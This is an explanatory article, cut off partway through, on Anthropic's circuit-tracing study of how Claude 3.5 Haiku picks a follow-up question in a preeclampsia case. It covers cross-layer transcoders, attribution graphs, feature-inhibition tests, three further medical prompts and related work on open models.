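# The medical diagnosis case study in Anthropic's attribution-graph research

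## The question and the method

The medical diagnosis case study examines how one language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chooses a follow-up question about a patient. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in March 2025 as part of a longer paper on what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. The model could choose its question in two ways. It may first settle on a disease that would explain the case, and then pick a question that would help confirm it. Or it may go straight from the words of the case to a question that tends to follow such words in medical writing, without first identifying a disease.

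Medical schools teach differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms, then looks for findings that tell them apart. Sudden chest pain may come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung or acid reflux. The doctor might ask about a swollen calf because lung clots often form in the leg first. A model that asks about the calf may have reasoned the same way, by first considering a clot. Or it may have learned to associate chest pain directly with swollen calves because its training text often mentioned them together. We can't tell which happened from the question alone.

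In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight production model when the paper appeared. They looked for a candidate diagnosis, meaning a disease that the model represents internally as a possible explanation of the symptoms, whether or not it names the disease. In their main example, they found that the model represented preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder, and that suppressing this representation changed the question the model asked.

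The reasoning steps at issue here, if they exist, happen within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from the text so far to a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). This latent reasoning leaves no text behind, so finding it means looking at the network's internal activity. Asking the model to explain itself would not be enough, because the reasoning that models often write out as text (a chain of thought) does not always match what produced the answer.

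A high benchmark score would not settle the matter either. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing patient. The model could score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. Its record on similar patients would be more relevant, but which patients count as similar depends on the disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify. So the doctor needs to know something about the process that produced the output. That seems a good reason to look inside the model, though it leaves open whether anyone has good enough instruments to do so.

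### Features in place of neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which a stack of layers reads and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position using large collections of simple units called neurons.

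Most of the model's neurons seem to respond to several things with no obvious connection, which makes the model hard to interpret. It would be easier if one neuron became active only for pregnancy and another only for high blood pressure. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

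Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out the method, got round this by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder. Its job is to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a different set of units, called features. Only a few features are active on any given input, and a feature often stands for a concept that a person can recognise. At layer ℓ, where the residual stream is $x^{\ell}$, the transcoder computes its feature activations as

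$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ measures how strongly the residual stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps a measurement that exceeds a threshold and sets the rest to zero. From these activations the transcoder rebuilds the MLP output of layer ℓ:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

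The sum runs over all layers up to ℓ because a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 3, for example, can write to the outputs of layer 3 and every layer above it, with separate decoder weights for each.

Training lowers the total of two losses:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

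The first loss is the squared distance between the reconstructed output and the real one, $y^{\ell}$. The second penalizes each active feature *i* according to its activation and the size of the vector it writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more penalty than a moderately active one, and the total is close to a count of active features. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *c* sets how quickly it levels off. The two losses conflict because a transcoder with more active features can copy the model better but is harder for a person to read.

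Letting features write across layers shortens the paths that a researcher has to trace. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all meant Copenhagen, each amplifying the one before. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. In a pair of graphs for a single analogy between capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with the one-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. However, the shorter path may hide steps that the original model takes.

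Later work has cast doubt on whether this second network is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had tried using the model's own neurons, with weak activity set to zero, and found them clearly worse than features on their measures, though they expected that graphs made from raw neurons would still be useful. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders but break up a layer's activity without modelling how the layer computes it. They then traced circuits in the neurons directly. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network on which much of the early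 pessimism rested. In November 2026, a Goodfire study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, described neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

Anthropic has also returned to studying neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on November 23, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the token "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it asks who wrote the Gospel that comes after Luke's. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and a neuron's output kept roughly the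 same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If these results hold up in larger models, someone could repeat the medical case study without having to trust a second network. It is less clear that Anthropic will, since Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved over the past year from reverse-engineering whole models towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

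### Building an attribution graph

Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features gives a replacement model, an approximation whose errors build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore made a corrected version called the local replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs at each layer and position, and added those differences back as constants. They also froze the attention patterns (which positions each attention head draws on, and how much) and the divisors the model uses to normalise its activity at their values from the original run.

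With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but may drift away from it elsewhere. Because the corrections force the match, it doesn't show that the two models work by the same steps, a property the paper calls mechanistic faithfulness. Testing for that requires disturbing both models and comparing how they respond.

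An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model produces one output token from one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the error nodes, which represent the differences between the replacement model and the original. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs of its own, and nobody can interpret it. Error nodes sometimes prevent any explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Plain clinical English, as used in the diagnosis case study, is much easier to analyze with this method.

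The edges carry the arithmetic. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from what the source writes to what the target reads, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. With attention and normalisation fixed, all these routes are linear, and the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

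In an invented example, a target feature has a threshold of 1.0 and three sources. The first source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, which makes an edge of 2.0. The other two edges are 0.6 and −0.4. The edges sum to 2.2, which is above the threshold, so the target fires. Reversing the first source's activation to −4 changes its edge to −2.0. The sum drops to −1.8, and the target stays off.

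A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale these values so that each node's inputs sum to 1, which gives a matrix *M*. M² gives the strength of all two-step paths, M³ gives the strength of all three-step paths, and the sum over paths of every length, M + M² + M³ + …, equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. The researchers use this sum to find how much each node influences the output through all paths together. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence, which cuts the nodes roughly tenfold and the edges about five-hundredfold. On one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

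Because attention is frozen, the graph records what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it, and pruning does not fix this. Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945, and the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt. The trace was correct but did not explain why the model chose that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled in much of this gap four months later. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, gives each position a score that depends jointly on the information there and the information at the position attending to it. The score splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, and the largest terms indicate what the head was matching. In the World War II example,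 certain heads favoured positions where a "correct answer" feature was active, and altering that feature altered the model's choice. However, the newer method uses sparse autoencoders at every layer, so steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear and explanations of those steps may hold only for the prompt being studied. The medical graphs predate this method, so they do not explain the attention that carries information from the symptoms at the start of a prompt to the question at the end.

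Researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at passages of text on which it is active and at the tokens it promotes. They combine features with related meanings into feature groups, which become the boxes in the published diagrams. This grouping partly makes up for individual features being too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, so anyone who wants to say that the model "represents" something usually has to gather several features by hand and judge which ones belong.

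That judgement takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu used the language model GPT-5 mini instead, having it describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups, for about 5 to 60 cents a graph. They tested the procedure on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, using 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It found a group for the unstated middle step, Texas in this example, 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found. Diagnosis from a list of symptoms is probably harder than state capitals, but a tool like this would let researchers check hundreds of clinical prompts, whereas Lindsey and colleagues published four.

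### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it supplies hypotheses about Haiku, which have to be tested in Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues introduce these tests with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened and the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That answer is hard to explain unless Haiku was looking up the capital of whatever state it had represented.

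Inhibition experiments of this kind use constrained patching. The researchers choose a group of features and a range of layers, change the group's activations, and calculate once what the MLP outputs in that range would then be. They hold the outputs at those values while the original model computes the later layers. Adding the change at each layer as the model runs would risk counting it twice, because what a feature writes to layer 2 may already affect what the model computes at layer 3.

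The researchers usually do more than switch the group off. In the invented example, setting the first source to zero would have been enough, since the remaining edges sum to 0.2. In a real model, setting features to zero often leaves the output unchanged, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they must overcorrect because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a successful inhibition shows the effect of pushing a representation hard in the opposite direction, which is somewhat different from the effect of removing it.

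Some of the results are certain before anyone runs the experiment. If a graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a token, then inhibiting A and patching the layers up to the one where B reads must reduce B by the amount on the edge. This is because the edge is a fixed linear weight and Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention frozen in their experiments. The −1.8 above is a result of this kind. The effects on C and the token do test the graph, because there the original model can behave in ways the graph did not predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important check, and they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. They still had some choice in what to report, since they typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

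### How close the copy is

The medical diagnosis study examines Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoder for this model has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error, averaged across layers, is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also built a more accurate transcoder for a much smaller research model with 18 layers, with an error of about 11.5% and 88 active features.

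To test whether the graphs predict real effects, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the measured change in other features with the influence that the graph had assigned. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The researchers do not name the model they tested. The method presumably guarantees some of the agreement, since direct effects within the patched layers are bound to match.

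A more demanding test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Over further layers the directions diverged, and the sizes diverged even more. These measurements come from the 18-layer model, and Haiku's larger reconstruction error gives no reason to expect closer agreement there. The divergence matters for the diagnosis case because a chain from symptoms to a disease to a question has to run through many layers.

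An often-quoted figure also comes from the 18-layer model, whose replacement model picks the same next token as the original 50% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure but notes that the model is relatively small. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. They also tested the replacement model without corrections, whereas every attribution graph comes from a corrected one.

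Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the procedure as a whole gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, including the four medical prompts, and describe them as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

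## The preeclampsia prompt

The main example is a short case like those in medical exams. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The user's message ends partway through a sentence about the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has to finish it. Its most likely answer is "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

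Both answers are signs of preeclampsia, which the prompt never mentions. Whether the model reached them sensibly depends partly on the medical facts.

### What the symptoms suggest

Preeclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy that starts in the placenta and raises the mother's blood pressure. Frolkis, Ergenc and Heneghan (2026), in *Liver Conditions Specific to Pregnancy*, define it as a systolic pressure (the first number) above 140, a diastolic pressure (the second) above 90, or both. The high reading must occur at least twice, four hours apart, after 20 weeks of pregnancy, in a woman whose blood pressure was previously normal. She must also have at least one further problem, such as protein in the urine, a severe headache, lasting blind spots, raised liver enzymes or poor growth of the fetus.

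HELLP syndrome is a dangerous condition on the same spectrum as preeclampsia. The name stands for hemolysis (the breakdown of red blood cells), elevated liver enzymes and low platelets (the cells that help blood clot). According to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, 10 to 20 percent of women with severe preeclampsia develop HELLP.

The main alternative in this case is biliary disease, which affects the gallbladder and the ducts that carry bile from the liver to the gut. Cholecystitis is inflammation of the gallbladder, usually caused by a gallstone blocking its duct. In cholestasis, bile flows poorly, and the form specific to pregnancy causes itching and raises bile acid levels in the blood. *Acute Cholecystitis in Pregnancy* (Sabonyte-Balsaitiene, Sleivyte and colleagues, 2026) describes sudden, persistent pain in the upper abdomen, often on the right, as the first symptom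 of acute cholecystitis. About half of patients have nausea and vomiting, and liver tests may be abnormal.

Cholecystitis could therefore explain the woman's pain, nausea and liver enzymes, but not her blood pressure. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, lists normal blood pressure among the features that separate gallbladder disease from preeclampsia. Her systolic pressure is 162, which is well above normal and higher than the 140 to 159 range that Frolkis and colleagues class as non-severe hypertension. Preeclampsia is also much more common, affecting about 4.4% of pregnancies worldwide, while acute cholecystitis affects well under 1%.

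A doctor would need to distinguish preeclampsia from cholecystitis because the treatments are so different. The definitive treatment for preeclampsia is to deliver the baby, who would be very premature at 30 weeks. For cholecystitis, surgeons usually remove the gallbladder.

Visual disturbances are worth asking about. They are relatively rare in preeclampsia, according to BMJ Best Practice's *History and exam* page, but they may predict eclampsia, in which the mother has seizures. Proteinuria is an odder answer to a question about symptoms, because a symptom is something the patient notices, whereas protein in the urine is usually detected by a laboratory test. A table in *Yellow Fever in Pregnancy*, a 2026 review that covers diseases resembling yellow fever, likewise lists headache and visual problems as symptoms and proteinuria as a laboratory finding.

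The model's second choice, proteinuria, fits the disease better than it fits the question, as we would expect if the model were choosing based on the disease. However, medical writing about pregnant women with high blood pressure mentions proteinuria so often that a direct association between the two could produce the same mistake.

### From findings to a question

The attribution graph traces the features that led to the answer, starting with those that represent details about the patient. Lindsey and colleagues found groups of features for pregnancy, pain in the right upper abdomen, headache, high blood pressure, and liver conditions and tests. Nausea has no group of its own in their simplified diagram.

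Together, these groups activate the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contribute only weakly. This weighting is partly sound medically, because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy and in the weeks after birth. *Yellow Fever in Pregnancy* calls timing and blood pressure the key clues for telling severe preeclampsia from viral hepatitis or yellow fever. But most pregnant women do not have preeclampsia, and pregnancy does little to distinguish it from cholestasis or gallstones. On a maternity ward, where every patient is pregnant or has just given birth, a doctor would rely much more on blood pressure.

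A strong connection in the graph does not mean that a finding is strong evidence for the diagnosis, or that the model would answer differently without it. A simple test would be to change the blood pressure to 118/74, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and see whether the preeclampsia features weakened. Lindsey and colleagues do not report such a test, so the model might suspect preeclampsia in almost any pregnant woman with abdominal pain.

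Features for other diagnoses are also active, particularly for biliary disorders such as cholecystitis and cholestasis. A doctor's list would probably be longer. *Educational Case*, a teaching article on HELLP syndrome, lists eight possible causes of upper abdominal pain in late pregnancy, including ulcers, pancreatitis, hepatitis and acute fatty liver of pregnancy. The simplified diagram shows biliary disorders as the only alternative to preeclampsia, though the full graph contains many more medical features.

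The preeclampsia features activate five groups of features that represent further signs of the disease: visual deficits, protein in the urine, swelling, bleeding and pain in the upper middle abdomen. The first two groups lead to the model's two most likely answers.

They also seem to be better choices than at least two of the others. Swelling is very common in preeclampsia, but BMJ Best Practice advises against using it for diagnosis because it does not distinguish women who have the condition from those who do not. Asking about more abdominal pain would add little because the woman already has severe pain nearby. The graph does not show why the model preferred the better choices. The model may have some way of favouring informative questions, or "visual disturbances" may be the phrase that most often follows a case like this in medical texts about preeclampsia.

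### The features grouped as "preeclampsia"

The preeclampsia box in the diagram combines several kinds of feature. Some are most active on the word "preeclampsia" itself. The prompt does not contain that word, so the rest of the case must have activated them. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model is using much the same internal machinery as it would if the prompt had included the word. Other features respond to discussions of the disease's symptoms, and others respond broadly to any passage about the condition. The researchers grouped them because each indicates that the model is "thinking about" preeclampsia in some way.

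This grouping could make it hard to tell whether the model identified a disease or went straight from the words of the case to a question. A feature that responds to lists of preeclampsia symptoms might be active simply because the prompt is such a list. If that feature then promoted other symptoms from similar lists, the model would be doing something close to the direct route, even though the diagram would show a box labelled "preeclampsia" in the middle. The features for the word "preeclampsia" itself are much harder to explain this way.

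Queloz and Beckmann point out that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several representations with slightly different contents and roughly the same role. They take the graph as evidence that Haiku used the diagnosis as an intermediate step. That is probably right, but researchers could check whether these features share a role by suppressing each kind separately. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the whole group at once, so their experiment does not show which kind produced the effect.

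### Suppressing the diagnosis

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set the preeclampsia features in the original model to −2 times their normal activation. The model's most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which the researchers describe as a common symptom of biliary disorders such as cholecystitis.

Their figure also gives the activity of the six other groups as a percentage of the original level. Four fell to 0%, one fell to 37%, and one stayed at 98%. The group that barely changed is presumably the biliary one, because the researchers report that the features for preeclampsia's associated symptoms shut down. If so, the biliary diagnosis did not grow stronger without the preeclampsia features, and the answer changed because the support for visual disturbances had gone.

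Some of these falls may have been certain in advance, so the new answer is better evidence. It shows that the preeclampsia group affects which question Haiku asks on this prompt.

The researchers reversed the preeclampsia features instead of just removing them, so the experiment does not show that Haiku needs these features to ask about vision. If the model also had a direct link from high blood pressure and headache to visual disturbances, that link might be strong enough to produce the original answer with the features removed, but not with them reversed. The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a direct link of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues report no experiment in which they set the preeclampsia features to zero.

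The size of the effect is also unclear. The published figures for the Dallas prompt include probabilities, starting with 98% for "Austin" before any intervention, but the medical figure shows only the answers. Visual disturbances may have been much more probable than proteinuria or only slightly more, and decreased appetite may have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

The researchers tested the Dallas example much more thoroughly. They inhibited each of the main feature groups in turn, then swapped in features for five other places, including Georgia and the Byzantine Empire. For the preeclampsia prompt, they report a single intervention. They do not report suppressing the biliary group, running a control that suppressed unrelated features by the same amount, or repeating the experiment on reworded versions of the case.

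The missing control is perhaps the least worrying of these gaps. Strongly inhibiting any large group of medical features might disrupt the model's answer, but general disruption would be unlikely to produce a sensible medical question like the one about decreased appetite. The lack of rewordings seems more serious, since Lindsey and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to the format of medical prompts.

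A swap like the ones in the Dallas example would also help. For instance, researchers could suppress the preeclampsia features, insert features for pancreatitis, and see whether the model asks about pain spreading to the back, a symptom that *Educational Case* says points to that disease. If the question changed to suit each new disease, that would be strong evidence that the represented diagnosis determines what the model asks.

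### The role of the rival diagnosis

The evidence that preeclampsia affected the model's choice of question is stronger than the evidence that the model made a differential diagnosis. To do that, it would have had to weigh preeclampsia against biliary disease and choose a question to tell them apart.

The graph shows that biliary features were active while the model chose its original answer, but that alone does not mean they influenced it. A question about vision would help distinguish the two diseases, since gallbladder disease does not typically affect sight. But a model that had considered only preeclampsia could have asked the same question, because visual disturbances are a sign of preeclampsia. To find out whether the biliary features influenced the answer, researchers would have to suppress them, leave the preeclampsia features alone, and check whether the model still asked about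 vision. Lindsey and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open questions: whether there are cases in which a model tries to distinguish between two roughly equal diagnoses and the graph shows it doing so.

There is a better case that the biliary features led to the new question once the preeclampsia features were suppressed. AMBOSS, a medical reference work, lists loss of appetite as a feature of acute cholecystitis, and the children's hospital Valley Children's lists it as a common symptom of gallstones on its page *Abdominal Pain in Pregnancy From Gallstones*. Haiku also explained the new question by saying that the case suggested acute cholecystitis or biliary disease.

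Loss of appetite is a weak clue because it can accompany nausea from many causes. A doctor who suspected gallstones might do better to ask about pain spreading to the right shoulder, or about trouble with fatty food, which Sabonyte-Balsaitiene and colleagues report in almost all cases of acute cholecystitis in pregnancy. Nobody has reported suppressing both diagnoses together, which would show whether the question about appetite depends on the biliary features.

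With its preeclampsia features reversed, the model produced a plausible explanation for the new question, but the explanation has its own problems. It includes the claim that the suspected illness is more common during pregnancy. Pregnancy does make gallstones more likely, but Sabonyte-Balsaitiene and colleagues find that acute cholecystitis is no more common in pregnant women than in others. The explanation also leaves out the blood pressure of 162/98, which is the most important number in the case and the finding that fits gallbladder disease least.

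### The model's own explanation

Without any intervention, Haiku gives a short rationale after its answer, writing that the case strongly suggests preeclampsia and that visual disturbances are a warning sign of progression to severe preeclampsia or HELLP syndrome. The diagnosis it states matches the hidden step that researchers found inside the model.

This gives some support to the researchers' labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model can report how it reached its answer. Haiku wrote the rationale after the answer, so the rationale could not have produced the answer, and by then the model could read both the case and its own reply. Anyone with medical training who read the same case and question would probably name preeclampsia too, without knowing how the model had chosen.

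The two accounts also give slightly different purposes for the question. The diagram presents visual deficits as an additional sign that could confirm the diagnosis, while the rationale presents them as a sign that the disease is getting worse. The second reason may be better. Under Frolkis and colleagues' definition, this woman might already qualify as having preeclampsia if a second reading confirmed her high blood pressure, because raised liver enzymes can count as the further problem. Asking about her vision would then help more in judging how much danger she is in than in identifying her disease. The graph can't distinguish these purposes, since a connection from preeclampsia to visual deficits would look the same in either case.

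### How far the example reaches

Lindsey and colleagues present the case as a proof of concept. They chose textbook symptoms with one clear candidate diagnosis, and they acknowledge that real differential diagnosis usually involves more ambiguous cases and many possible courses of action. Memorised associations should work best on textbook cases, because the model has probably read many similar ones.

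The researchers describe their diagram as a partial account. It appears to capture the main path to the answer, but many other features were active, including some for medical concepts with less obvious relevance to the diagnosis. They warn that one brief case study does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the finding can justify "local" trust, meaning trust in the model for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. Even that seems slightly generous, because the evidence comes from one description of one patient. A doctor with a similar patient would still need to know whether the preeclampsia features respond properly to that patient's blood pressure, and no published experiment on this prompt has tested that.

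## Other medical prompts and larger clinical studies

Lindsey and colleagues published three more medical prompts alongside the preeclampsia case, each with an attribution graph and a short description of its main paths. Like the main prompt, each describes a patient and stops where the model has to say what to ask. The researchers describe no inhibition experiments for these three prompts, so the graphs are untested hypotheses about how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its questions.

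### Headache, fever and breathlessness

The first patient is a 35-year-old woman whose severe headache began that morning at the gym. The pain is at the back of her head and, she says, much worse than her usual headaches. Ibuprofen has not helped, and she feels nauseous and a bit dizzy. Haiku's answer is to ask about neck stiffness, with the explanation that this could indicate a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood leaks into the space around the brain.

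The graph fits this explanation fairly well. Headache features activate features for subarachnoid haemorrhage and for sudden "thunderclap" headaches, and these promote the word "neck". Features for neurological symptoms in general also contribute.

However, a group of features for symptoms of meningitis is also active. Meningitis is an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Lindsey and colleagues note that it is not particularly likely here, and the prompt mentions no fever. The meningitis features get some of their input from the haemorrhage features, so the model may simply associate the two diseases. Both can irritate those membranes and stiffen the neck.

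A doctor might first want to know how quickly the pain reached its peak, which the prompt leaves out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar patient whose headache peaked within seconds. She does not mention this, and the model never asks. The paper also cites a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with the full history and in only 13.8% with a fifth of it. In Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, the user has already decided that someone should ask a question, so the graphs cannot show whether Haiku would have asked one unprompted.

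The second patient is a 24-year-old woman with a sudden severe headache, confusion, a temperature of 102.5°F (39.2°C), a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. She lived in a college dormitory until two days ago. Haiku responds with a question about a rash. Features for neck stiffness activate meningitis features, which promote "rash". The question is medically sound because a rash is a well-known sign of meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis and spreads in shared housing.

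It is also weak evidence of an intermediate diagnosis. The symptoms strongly suggest meningitis, and health warnings mention fever, stiff neck and rash together so often that a direct association could produce the same answer. The user's sentence also breaks off after "whether she has a", which rules out "neck stiffness" or "visual disturbances" and leaves few symptoms that fit grammatically. The researchers' short description mentions no input from the fever, although fever is one of the main differences between this patient and the woman at the gym.

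The third patient is a 45-year-old man who has been tired and increasingly short of breath for a month. He struggles to keep up at tennis, and his ankles swell by evening and recover overnight. Haiku's follow-up question is about chest pain. Its graph contains two candidate diagnoses: heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which the heart's own blood supply suddenly drops.

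The heart-failure features receive clear input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, and they activate features for coughing, another symptom of heart failure. The features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers do not know what else activates them. The cause could be features for heart trouble in general, or it could lie in the uninterpretable error nodes.

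Lindsey and colleagues call asking about chest pain an excellent way to tell these diagnoses apart, because acute coronary syndrome more typically causes severe chest pain. But they cannot tell from the graph whether Haiku compares how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis. They also cannot tell whether it is responding to the danger of acute coronary syndrome, which is the main reason it gives in its written explanation.

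A simpler explanation is that both groups of features promote "chest", and the model may have chosen it because the support from the two diagnoses added up. A model that chose questions this way would favour symptoms that its candidate diagnoses share, and asking about those usually does little to distinguish them. The headache prompt may have worked similarly, since a stiff neck is a sign of both haemorrhage and meningitis. If so, the model's questions would resemble differential diagnosis only when the most strongly supported symptom happened to be informative.

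Lindsey and colleagues' summary is that part of the model's reasoning often follows logical steps, while many heuristics contribute in parallel. Some of these heuristics seem more clinically sound than others. These three prompts support that description better than they support a general claim that Haiku makes a diagnosis before it asks a question.

### Repeating the work on open models

Outside researchers cannot run the missing experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they can run similar ones on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library for this purpose. The library builds attribution graphs and lets users change a feature's activity to see how the output responds. Its first examples concerned multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.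 PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists much larger models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the preeclampsia prompt with this tool. Someone may have tried it privately, since *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the graph-hosting website Neuronpedia, reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs. Neuronpedia also lists a feature in Gemma-2-27B whose automatic label describes medical text about pregnancy complications, especially preeclampsia. That model is not on the tool's list, but a researcher could look for similar features in the models that are.

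The closest published work is *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, in which Tan, Xue and colleagues made attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B as it named a disease from a list of symptoms. On a diabetes case, the model answered correctly, mostly through direct links from the symptoms to the disease. The graph also contained chains through intermediate medical concepts, some of them sound and some mistaken.

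The second case shows that multi-step reasoning can be worse than a direct association. The patient had fever, weight loss and thrush, and the correct answer was HIV. The model had direct links from these symptoms to HIV, but it gave more weight to a chain that ran from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection, and finally to tuberculosis, which was wrong. Pneumococcus is a different bacterium from the one that causes tuberculosis. The model would still have passed a test that checked only whether it used intermediate steps.

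Tan and colleagues then further trained the model on about 24,000 medical examples, changing only its MLP layers. The new version answered HIV, and its graph showed a medically much sounder path through opportunistic infections (which take hold when immunity is weak) and immune deficiency. On a broader benchmark, though, the training raised accuracy only from 50.8% to 52.3%, so the improved graph may not reflect a general change in how the model diagnoses. The case study also relies on graphs alone, without an inhibition experiment.

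### Disease categories in hospital notes

A handful of graphs cannot show how common medical representations are. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using 8,617 hospital discharge notes. They sorted the notes into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory disease, respiratory disease and complications of pregnancy, based on the main diagnosis code that professional coders had assigned to each note.

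For each category, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the single feature that best separated its notes from the others. They measured the separation by AUC, which is the chance that the feature is more active on a random note from the category than on a random note from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. On notes held out of the search, the best single feature at each model's best layer scored between 0.80 and 0.92 in the Qwen models and between 0.70 and 0.90 in the Gemma models.

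A classifier that could use all of a layer's activity did only slightly better, with average scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on 10 of the 11 models.

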